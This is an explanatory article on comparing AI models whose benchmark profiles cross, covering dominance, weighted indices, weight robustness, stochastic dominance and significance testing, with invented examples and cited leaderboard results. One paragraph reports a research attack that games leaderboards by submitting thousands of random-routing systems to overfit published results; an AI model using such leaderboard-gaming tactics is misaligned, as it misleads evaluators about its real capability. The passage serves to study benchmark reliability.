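# Ranking AI models whose strengths differ: dominance, weighted indices and item response theory

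## What does it mean for two models' abilities to be incomparable?

Researchers measure what an AI model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A leading model has scores on dozens of benchmarks, and its strengths rarely match those of its rivals, so it is often unclear which of two models is more capable. There are three main ways to compare them. Dominance ranks one model above another only when it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. An index combines all the scores into a single number by a fixed rule, usually a weighted average. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed in educational testing, infers a hidden ability from the pattern of successes and failures. The choice of method affects more than rankings, because AI companies' safety policies and some laws attach duties to models above a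 given level of capability, or to the most advanced models at the time.

The strongest public models of November 2026 differ in this way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The top three were each tested at their highest effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a gain of five points over GPT-6 Astra, which had 57. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

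The models' order changes from test to test. Fable 5.2 beats Astra on a set of physics problems, on factual accuracy and on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions. But Artificial Analysis found Astra ahead on scientific research tasks, on robotics (79 against 75) and on building interactive 3D scenes, where human graders' preferences gave it a rating of 1,318 against Fable's 1,271. Neon ranks first for how well it presents the results of office work. It must also lose to each of the other two on at least one test, because both have a higher weighted average than Neon, which would be impossible if Neon matched or beat them on every test.

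The choice of tasks can change which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran the new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI, a research group, had found the same split one generation earlier with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and a record 170 for mathematics. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

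### Profiles and orderings

A model's capability profile is the list of its scores, one for each test or domain, with higher always better. Results where lower is better must therefore be converted first. For example, Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified penalising guesses by arguing that marking without a penalty rewards a model for attempting every question. Astra's hallucination rate at max effort is 59%, which subtracted from 100 would give an entry of 41 in its profile.

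Two models are incomparable when neither dominates the other. Their profiles cross when each model beats the other on at least one measure. If no scores are missing and the profiles are not identical, these two conditions are equivalent.

An ordering of models is total if, in every pair, one model stands above the other or the two tie. It is partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Both kinds are transitive, meaning that if X stands above Y and Y above Z, then X stands above Z. An index always produces a total ordering, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger. Dominance produces a partial ordering. Four invented models, with scores in per cent correct, show how much the two orderings can differ.

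| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Cybersecurity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 41 | 59 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 35 | 45 | 53.75 |
| D | 40 | 45 | 50 | 85 | 55 |

The mean ranks the four models in the order A, B, D, C. Dominance ranks only one of the six pairs, placing A above C because A beats C on every test. The other five pairs are incomparable because each model beats the other on at least one test. The mean places D above C although each wins two tests, and it places B one point below A although B scores 35 points higher in biology.

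### Why a pair may go unranked

The biggest obstacle is that the skills have no common measure. Coding and biology are both scored as per cent correct, but that score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the model's ability. Suppose harder questions replace a few of the biology ones, so that A drops from 40 to 35 while B still gets 75. A's mean falls to 58.75 and B now has the higher mean, though neither model has changed. Real profiles also mix units. On the usual Elo scale, the rating system from chess, Astra's lead of 47 points in 3D scenes means that graders would prefer its work about 57% of the time. The data don't determine how many points in physics that lead is worth, and running more tests won't help. Somebody has to decide how much each skill matters, or find a statistical reason for treating the skills as signs of one underlying ability.

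More testing does reduce noise. If a model would correctly answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a sample of n such questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(p(1−p)/n). The physics test in the Intelligence Index has 40 questions, so the standard error for a model that gets half of them right is about 8 percentage points. Suppose that each test in the table has 100 questions. A leads C by 5 points in each of mathematics, biology and cybersecurity, but the standard error of each difference is about 7 points if the errors are independent. (It is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because both face the same easy and hard ones.) So even the one clear ranking in the table, A above C, is uncertain. Using four times as many questions would halve the standard errors.

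Noise can also produce crossings that are not real. If one model is truly better on each of ten tests by one standard error of the difference, it has only about an 18% chance of scoring higher on all ten. Some published gaps are clearly small enough to be noise. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports 1,204 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and 1,202 for Claude Opus 5.5, so these scores don't show which of the two is better at 3D scenes. The crossing between Fable and Astra seems more likely to be real because Fable's interval ends at 1,297, below Astra's score of 1,318, though Astra's score also has a margin of error.

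Sometimes two models can't be compared because the tests were never run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. A missing score is easy to overlook, because the remaining scores may seem to settle the ranking. If the table had no cybersecurity column, B would beat D on everything, because D's 85 would be missing.

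A test that has become too easy leaves a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. If a rival model also gets nearly everything right, the two are level on that test, and we would need a harder test of the same kind to find out which does better on harder problems.

### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equal", which she calls being "on a par". Suppose a buyer with no special use in mind finds neither model A nor model B more capable. If they were equal, any improvement to A would make it better than B. But raising A's coding score from 80 to 81 hardly seems enough to do that, so they are not equal. Chang also argues that they are not incomparable. A version of A so weak that B is clearly better could be improved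 in small steps, each in one respect, until it is A again. She finds it implausible that one such step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that A and B are on a par. This second argument is more doubtful, because it has the same form as the old puzzle about which grain turns some sand into a heap. John Broome holds that in such cases it is merely vague which item is better. "Incomparable" in the technical sense, where neither model dominates, covers both pairs on a par and pairs that do not compare at all.

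The argument about the extra point matters in practice, because indices do produce ties. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly on its factual-knowledge test, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. When it did not have the right answer, Fable 5.1 guessed 72.6% of the time, against 63.6% for Fable 5. The combined score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, both as percentages of all questions, and gives each model 43.4. The models tie because the score lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer, but a user who checks every answer should prefer Fable 5.1, and one who checks none may well prefer Fable 5.

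### Scores depend on the conditions of the test

A profile belongs to a model under stated conditions, and changing the effort setting alone can change the order of two models. On GDP.pdf, one of the office-work tests in the index, Artificial Analysis measured 33.4% for Gemini 4 Neon at high effort and 28.0% at the higher setting, "xhigh". The older Gemini 4 Carbon scored 28.4% at high effort, so Neon beats it by five points at high effort but trails it by 0.4 points at xhigh. Neon's overall index is a point higher at xhigh, so the profiles of its two settings cross, with each scoring higher than the other on at least one test.

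Coding scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model open files, execute commands and try again. Neon scored 59 on the firm's coding-agent index in Google's harness, and Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Anthropic's. Because the harnesses differed, the one-point difference is very weak evidence about the models alone. Testers also choose how to word the prompt and extract the answer, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out testing parameters and prompt templates along with the tests.

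The ranking can also depend on the budget. Fable 5.2 at max effort cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per index task, while Neon at xhigh cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes. It is fair to compare each model at its top setting or to compare them at equal cost, but the two methods may rank the models differently.

Safeguards complicate comparisons most in high-stakes fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has added protections against misuse in these two fields. When those protections flagged a question to the earlier Fable 5, a fallback could pass it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen on about 8% of index tasks, mostly scientific questions, so the published score partly measured Opus. Developers who used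 the API without the fallback got a refusal instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some testers tried to measure Fable 5 without Opus's influence, and others scored what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. Both approaches are reasonable, because customers want to know what the product does, while people worried about stolen or misused models want to know what the underlying model can do without the protections.

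### Which decisions need a ranking

Choosing a model requires a ranking only for the work at hand. A biology laboratory can choose B from the table and ignore the means. Even for general use, the model at the top of an index may not be the best choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, advises that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. An employer may also need to know whether any model is good enough, which a ranking does not show. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

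Tracking progress requires a total ordering, and preferably a scale on which differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI can report how long each model led only because its index, the ECI, puts every model it scores on one scale. GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. With profiles alone, there is often no single leader, and a new release may be better than its predecessor in some areas and worse in others. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the coding-agent index.

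A company that wants extra safeguards on any model able to help with serious cyberattacks needs to know whether the model's cybersecurity score passes a threshold, not how the model compares with others. If the threshold is 80, D needs the safeguards and A does not, even though A has the higher mean score.

A rule that covers every model above a fixed score requires only an agreed score, with no comparison between models. But if a rule covers "the most advanced models", regulators have to compare them, and the ranking method determines who has to comply. If the rule covers the top two models by mean score, it includes A and B but exempts D, the best of the four at cybersecurity. If it covers every model that no other model dominates, it includes A, B and D.

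## When is one model better whatever weights are used?

In the table of four invented models, A beats C on every test, so no choice of weights can put C ahead. More generally, one model's weighted average is at least as high as another's under every set of non-negative weights exactly when it scores at least as high on every test.

The proof is short. Suppose model X scores x₁, …, x_d on d tests, model Y scores y₁, …, y_d, and the weights w₁, …, w_d are non-negative and add up to 1. X's index minus Y's index is

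w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + w_d(x_d − y_d).

If X scores at least as high as Y on every test, no term is negative, so the sum is not negative. Conversely, suppose X's index is at least as high under every set of weights. Putting all the weight on the first test makes each model's index equal to its first score, so x₁ must be at least y₁. The same argument works for every other test. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for economic indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, and call a ranking that no weights can reverse "fully robust". Ruling out zero weights would change little, because if X scored lower than Y on one test, a weight close enough to 100% on that test would still put X's index below Y's.

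If X dominates Y, X has the higher index whenever all the weights are positive, because dominance requires X to score higher on at least one test. But a user who cares only about a test on which X and Y tie has no reason to prefer X. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, therefore use a stricter definition, under which a model dominates another only if it scores higher on every test. The dominant model then has the higher index whatever weights are used, even if some are zero.

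Foster and colleagues point out that rescaling a test doesn't affect dominance if the scores stay in the same order. It can, however, change which model has the higher average. If the biology examiners gave a point only for two correct answers in a row, B's 75% would become about 56% and A's 40% would become 16%, assuming independent errors. B's mean would then be 54.3, above A's 54, but A would still dominate C.

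Surprisingly, Microsoft's Phi-4 dominated Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, on all three measures in one study. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* Phi-4 got 79% right with about 380 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning got 72% right with about 6,070 tokens and followed the formatting instructions slightly less often. The order could well be different on harder problems.

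### Non-dominated models that never come first

If every weight is positive, no other model dominates the one with the highest index, because a model that did would have a higher index. A buyer who plans to rank models by weighted average can therefore discard the dominated ones before choosing the weights. In the table, this removes only C.

A model can be non-dominated and still not come first under any weights. Suppose three models have the scores (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40) on two tests. None dominates another. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the models' indices are 100w, 100(1 − w) and 40. The larger of the first two is always at least 50, so the third model never comes first.

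This happens because a random mixture of the other two models beats the third. Sending each question at random to one of the two specialists would give an average score of 50 on each test. In general, a model comes first or ties for first under some set of weights exactly when no random mixture of the other models has a higher expected score on every test.

The third model may still be a sensible purchase. A buyer who can have only one model and needs some ability at both kinds of task may prefer a worst score of 40 to a worst score of 0. No weighted average can express that preference, so a buyer who rejects every model that doesn't rank first under some set of weights is assuming that a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another.

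The number of candidates that can come first depends on the data. In *Rank-optimal weighting*, Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016) searched for the most favourable weights for each of the 36 countries in the OECD's Better Life Index. They found that 19 countries could each come first under some set of weights, while the other 17 could not come first under any.

### Why dominance fades as tests are added

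Adding a test can end one model's dominance over another, but it cannot create dominance between two models whose profiles cross. Anyone can therefore bring a model into the non-dominated set by adding one test on which it comes first.

Suppose that two models each have an even chance of winning each of d tests, that results on different tests are independent, and that there are no ties. The first model wins every test with probability 2^(−d), so the probability that one of the two wins every test is 2^(1−d). That is 1/2 for two tests, 1/8 for four, and 1/256 for nine, the number of tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

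However, models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others too, which makes dominance more common. If scores on two tests have a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r across models, the differences between two randomly chosen models also have correlation r. One model dominates when both differences have the same sign. If we plot one difference against the other and stretch the plot until the cloud of points is circular, the signs disagree in a share arccos(r)/π of the circle. The chance of dominance is therefore 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. It is 1/2 when r is 0, 2/3 when r is 0.5, and about 86% when r is 0.9.

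With two tests and no ties, dominance ranks a share (1 + tau)/2 of all pairs of models, where Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, use relationships like this to study how often rankings are robust in indices of human development, economic freedom and environmental performance.

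Correlation matters even more when there are more tests. If every pair of tests has correlation 0.5, the chance that one of two models dominates is 2/(d + 1), where d is the number of tests. The d differences between the models' scores then behave like the gaps between d independent normal numbers and one extra number, and they all have the same sign only when the extra number is the smallest or the largest of the d + 1. For nine tests the chance is 20%, about fifty times the chance with independent tests.

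The non-dominated set also grows as tests are added. With one test and no ties, it contains one model. To add a test, sort the models from best to worst on the new test. The model in position i is non-dominated if none of the i − 1 models ahead of it dominates it on the old tests. If scores are independent, each of the first i models is equally likely to be in position i. The chance that the model there is non-dominated is therefore the expected size of the non-dominated set for i models on the old tests, divided by i. Adding these chances over all positions gives the expected size with the extra test. This recursion appears in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009). For 50 models with independent scores, the expected sizes are as follows.

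| Number of tests | Expected number of non-dominated models out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 27.7 |
| 9 | 46.7 |

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found that dominance among n random points almost disappears at about 2·log₂(n) dimensions. If each point is a model and each dimension is a test, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models, and with d tests the first model in a pair has a 2^(−d) chance of dominating the second. When d is 2·log₂(n), only about one case of dominance is left in the whole group. For 50 models the threshold is between 11 and 12 tests, and many developers publish more scores than that for a single release.

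Real models are much easier to rank than this. Shan and colleagues compared 35 models using votes up to July 2025 from Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The votes covered five categories (general requests, code, mathematics, creative writing and following instructions). Only three models were non-dominated: versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. If scores in the five categories had been independent, about 21 or 22 models would have been non-dominated, so the scores must be strongly related. A later section discusses how far a single ability explains such relations. The result also depended on which categories were included. With only general requests, code and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only non-dominated model, but when following instructions replaced general requests, all three were non-dominated again.

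### Limiting the weights

Dominance is a very demanding standard because it has to hold for every possible set of weights, including extreme ones. A model that is worse than another at cybersecurity can't dominate it, however much better it is at everything else, because a user could give cybersecurity 100% of the weight. Most people would reject such weights for a measure of general capability, even if they couldn't agree on the right ones.

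Amartya Sen studied the same problem in welfare economics, with people in place of tests. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many economists that there was no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts that welfare economics then fell back on the "Pareto comparison", which counts a change as a definite improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This is dominance, and it cannot settle cases where some people gain and others lose.

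*Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) argues that many ordinary judgements need only partial comparability between people's welfare. For example, we can judge that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained without knowing the exact relative weight to give their welfare and his, because every reasonable weight gives the same answer. Sen therefore allowed a range of weights and ranked two outcomes only if every weight in the range gave the same ranking. This partial ordering ranks more pairs than dominance and fewer than a single index. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies the approach to problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

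Foster and colleagues show that any partial ordering that meets four conditions is equivalent to agreement over some set of weights. The ordering must be transitive, follow dominance where dominance applies, have no sudden jumps, and keep the order of two profiles when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Anyone who accepts these conditions only has to choose the set of weights.

To compare two models across a range of weights, we only need to check the extreme cases. The difference between their indices is a linear function of the weights, so it takes its lowest value at a corner of the permitted range. If each of four tests must have at least 20% of the weight, there are four corners, each with 40% on one test and 20% on the others. B does worst against C when coding has 40%, because C has its biggest lead there. B still wins by 59.2 to 57, so it ranks above C under all permitted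 weights. A does not rank above D under all of them, because D leads by 61 to 58 when cybersecurity has 40%. If the minimum is raised to 22%, cybersecurity can have at most 34%, and even then A leads by 58.8 to 58.6.

Each pair has its own tipping point.

| Ranking | Minimum weight per test that settles it | Robustness measure |
|---|---|---|
| A above C | 0% | 1.00 |
| B above C | 16.4% | 0.34 |
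| A above D | 21.9% | 0.13 |
| B above D | 22.9% | 0.08 |
| D above C | 24.0% | 0.04 |
| A above B | 24.3% | 0.03 |

Equal weights of 25% give a ranking for all six pairs, but the last two rankings hold only if the weights are almost exactly equal. The robustness measure in the last column comes from Foster and colleagues. It divides the winner's lead on the index by the sum of that lead and the loser's biggest lead on any one test. A leads B by 1 point on the index but trails by 35 in biology, so the measure is 1/(1 + 35), or about 0.03. The measure is 1 when no weights can reverse the ranking and near 0 when a small shift in the weights can.

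By this measure, a significant share of the comparisons between countries in the Human Development Index were fully robust, but many of those among the top ten countries had limited robustness. Comparisons among the leading AI models are likely to have limited robustness too, because their index scores are often only a few points apart while their scores on individual tests differ by much more.

Somebody still has to choose the limits on the weights. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) assumes that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. That is easier than agreeing on exact weights, but it means that rescaling a test can change the ranking, which cannot happen with full dominance. A 20% weight on a test has less effect on the index when the scores are spread over 5 points than when they are spread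 over 50.

### How sure can testers be that one model dominates?

All of this treats the scores as exact, but real scores contain measurement error. The claim that A beats C on every test is wrong if even one comparison truly goes the other way, so the standard method is to test each comparison separately and accept the claim only if all of them pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

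Each comparison can be tested at the 5% level, even though there are several. Testing several things at once usually calls for a stricter standard on each, because one may pass by luck, but here A must pass all of them. If the claim is false, A is no better than C on at least one test. A has at most a 5% chance of passing the comparison on that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all of them.

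True dominance is hard to show. With 100 questions per test and independent errors, even A's biggest lead over C, 10 points in coding, falls just short of the 1.645 standard errors that a one-sided significance test at the 5% level requires. If the observed gaps stayed the same, all four comparisons would pass with about 540 questions per test. If those gaps were the true ones, a tester would need about 1,800 questions per test for an 80% chance that all four pass.

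Dominance is hard to show partly because the claim is stronger than it has to be. A can dominate C while tying with it on some tests, but no amount of data can prove an exact tie. Medical researchers deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to ignore. With a margin of 5 points, a tester has to show that A is no more than 5 points worse than C on any test and better on at least one. Given the gaps in the table, about 190 questions per test would be enough, even with a stricter standard for showing that A is better on a test, to allow for its having four chances to do so.

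The size of the margin is also a judgement, and small shortfalls within it can add up. If each new model in a series scores 5 points lower than the one before, which a 5-point margin allows, the fifth scores 20 points lower than the first. This is a concern for safety rules that compare a model with its predecessors.

### A dominance ranking of code efficiency

In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) used dominance to rank 13 models by the efficiency of the code they write. They gave the models 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode and ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, in seven programming languages. They measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of each of the 9,455 correct solutions. They chose not to combine these measures because there is no common unit and priorities differ by application. For example, a phone app needs low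 energy use, while a cloud service needs speed.

On each measure, the team compared two models' solutions only on the same problem in the same language, and counted the better value as a win. They used the wins to estimate each model's strength on that measure. To test which differences were significant, they recalculated the strengths on 10,000 random resamples of the problems and corrected for testing 78 pairs of models. One model dominated another if it was significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none.

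GPT-6 Astra dominated eleven of the other twelve models on the LeetCode problems. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which could not be distinguished from Astra on any measure. On the ten heavier programs, Astra dominated ten models. It was the only model that was undominated in both sets.

The definition counts every non-significant difference as a tie, whereas a non-inferiority test requires evidence that any shortfall is small. A model can therefore dominate despite a shortfall if the data fail to show that the shortfall is real, which is more likely when there are few data. On the LeetCode problems, Astra dominated Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable's estimated win rate for memory was 51% against Astra's 50%. The difference may well be noise, but Rua and colleagues' claim that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting holds only if such differences really are zero. These ties are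 also not transitive, because two differences may each be too small to detect while their sum is large enough to detect.

Scarce data can also keep a weak model from being dominated. GLM-5.3-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was non-dominated on the heavier programs, but it solved only 22 of the 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from Astra. Failed tasks did not count against a model's efficiency. Astra solved all 70 tasks, so it would almost certainly have dominated GLM-5.3-flash if the share of tasks solved had been a fourth measure.

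Only 5 of the 78 pairs differed significantly in peak memory on the heavier programs, but Astra dominated Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini solely because of those differences. Without the memory measure, Opus 5.5 would have been non-dominated in both sets of problems. Astra's general lead in efficiency therefore seems well supported, but its being alone in first place depends on a measure on which few pairs of models differ significantly.

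### Finding the non-dominated models with fewer votes

When the scores come from human votes, testers can save effort by concentrating on the unclear cases. In each round, a method designed by Shan and colleagues compares every undecided model with randomly chosen opponents in every category and records its share of wins. It then estimates how far each model is from the boundary between dominated and non-dominated. Once that distance is clearly larger than the margin of error, the method classifies the model and collects no more votes to assess it. Under their statistical assumptions, the final set of non-dominated models is correct with a probability chosen in advance, which they set to 95% in their experiments. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models and the number of categories, and with the inverse square of the smallest distance between any model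 and the boundary.

They tested the method on three collections of past votes. The first covered the 35 models from the main Arena. The second covered eight search models, five of them non-dominated, in nine categories, and the third covered twelve vision models, three of them non-dominated, in eight categories. They treated the win rates in each collection as the true ones and drew votes from it at random with replacement. The method found the correct set of non-dominated models in all 100 trials on each collection. Three simpler methods did too, but needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many votes.

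However, the method used an average of 87 million votes for the main Arena, about 640 times as many as in the original collection. It may have used more votes than necessary, since no method made any mistakes. Still, this suggests that the Arena had far too few votes to establish its non-dominated set at that level of confidence. The set also depended on how the researchers handled ties. They had left out votes where the voter declared a tie or called both answers bad. When they counted these as half a win for each side, a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, became non-dominated.

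Publishing the non-dominated profiles also creates an opportunity for cheating. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, then used the published results to build a final system. In 49% of trials where the leaderboard revealed only new record averages, the final system came first on the public test but not on fresh questions. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed every new non-dominated profile. A submission can be non-dominated without setting a record average, so attackers get feedback more often. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often developers who are not trying to cheat run into the same problem.

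### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Stochastic dominance, a weaker form of dominance, can rank some models whose profiles cross. It treats the tests as interchangeable examples of a wider range of tasks and ignores which score belongs to which test. One model stochastically dominates another if, for any score, it reaches that score on at least as many tests. Suppose X scores 30, 50 and 90 on three tests and Y scores 40, 25 and 80. Y scores higher on the first test and X on the other two, so neither dominates in the ordinary sense. But when each model's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, Y's are 25, 40 and 80, and X is ahead at every position. X therefore has at least as high an average value however scores are valued, as long as a higher score is never worth less.

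With further assumptions, we can rank more pairs. Suppose an extra point is worth less when the score is already high, so that going from 40 to 50 matters more than going from 80 to 90. One model is then better under every such valuation if, when each model's scores are added from lowest to highest, its running total is never behind the other's. In the table, B's running totals are 41, 101, 161 and 236, and C's are 35, 80, 145 and 215, so B ranks above C. Similarly, A ranks above C and D, and B ranks above D. Two of the six pairs, A and B and C and D, stay unranked. But this method assumes that a point in biology is worth the same as a point in coding, an assumption that ordinary dominance was meant to avoid.

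Jansen, Nalenz and Schollmeyer (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, let users decide how much to assume when comparing classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on many data sets and by several criteria. The user states which results are better and, where possible, which improvements are bigger. One classifier ranks above another if its expected value is at least as high under every valuation that fits those statements. They check this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a linear function under constraints. To test whether an advantage could be due to chance, they randomly reassign the results between the two classifiers many times and count how often an advantage as large as the real one appears.

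*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a related test and applies it to language models scored on several measures. The test accounts for how the measures vary together, so it can distinguish a model that is accurate and fast on the same tasks from one that is accurate on some tasks and fast on others. It checks for "almost" dominance, which tolerates small violations, so users have to decide how large a violation to accept.

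## What does a weighted index assume?

Unlike dominance, a weighted index ranks every pair of models. Among the invented models, A scores 80 in coding, 70 in mathematics, 40 in biology and 50 in cybersecurity, while B scores 60, 60, 75 and 41. The plain average puts A ahead by 60 to 59. To get that answer, somebody had to choose the tests, put the scores on one scale, set the weights, pick a kind of average and decide how to treat missing results. A different decision on any one of these can put B ahead.

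The weights in an index set the rate at which one skill can make up for another. If coding has weight w₁ and biology has weight w₃, a model that loses one point in biology keeps the same index if it gains w₃/w₁ points in coding. Equal weights also assume a specific rate, one point in coding for one point in biology. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to country rankings from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cautions against the common reading that a skill with a weight of 25% is a quarter of what matters, because the weights in a weighted average work as trade-offs.

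### Choosing the tests

Suppose the builder adds a second biology test, and both models get the same scores on it as on the first. With five equally weighted tests, B leads 62.2 to 56, because biology now has 40% of the weight. A collection with many tests of one skill favours models good at that skill, unless the builder groups the tests by skill and weights the groups.

Grouping tests also requires judgement. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index counts Terminal-Bench 4.0 as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, although in both tests the model works by typing commands into a terminal. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got 67% on the first, the best result of any model, and only 34% on the second, so the two tests evidently measure different things. If they measured the same thing, their combined 25% of the weight would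 be double counting.

Leaving a test out gives it a weight of zero. The index consists mainly of English text tasks, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, so how well a model handles Swahili has no effect on its rank. A test on which all the leading models score about the same has almost no effect on how those models rank, whatever its official weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for this reason.

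### Putting the scores on one scale

If the biology test offers four options per question, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% by guessing. The usual correction subtracts 25 from each score and multiplies the result by 100/75, so that pure guessing earns 0 and a perfect score remains 100. A's 40 becomes 20 and B's 75 becomes 66.7. If the other tests need no correction, B now leads 56.9 to 55. The correction widens B's lead in biology from 35 points to 46.7, which has the same effect on the ranking as raising biology's weight by a third relative to the other tests.

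Another common method gives the worst model on each test 0 and the best 100, and places the rest proportionally in between. On this scale A averages 58.2 and B 52.5. Now add a fifth model that can't code at all, with scores on the other tests inside the existing range. B's coding score moves from halfway between the worst and the best to three quarters of the way up, which raises B's average to 58.8 and puts B ahead of A. Adding a weak model can also reverse the order of two others on scales based on the average and spread of the current models.

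Fixed end points avoid this problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income, scales life expectancy between 20 and 85 years, whatever the current highest and lowest national figures are. Artificial Analysis also uses fixed end points for the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. It subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

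The divisor affects the exchange rate between AA-Briefcase and the other tests as much as the official weight of 15% does. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. An extra 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as an extra 5 percentage points on the coding test FrontierCode or 15 on the document test GDP.pdf. Dividing by 4,000 would have halved the influence of AA-Briefcase without changing its official weight.

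### Setting the weights

A beats B by 13 points on the average of coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and trails by 35 in biology. If biology has weight w and the other subjects share the rest equally, the two models tie when 13(1 − w) = 35w, which gives w = 13/48, or about 27%. B leads at any higher weight. Equal weighting gives biology 25% and puts A first, but someone who considers biology slightly more important than the other subjects, and gives it 28%, would rank B first.

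Equal weights don't give tests equal influence, because scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. Correlations between tests also affect their influence. In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) found that the influence of a component in well-known indices often differed considerably from its stated weight.

One alternative is to weight skills by how much people use them, as Artificial Analysis does in its indices for single professions. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to office work with many steps and 25% to business knowledge. This is sensible for an employer with a typical mix of work, though a rare task can matter more than a common one if mistakes in it are expensive.

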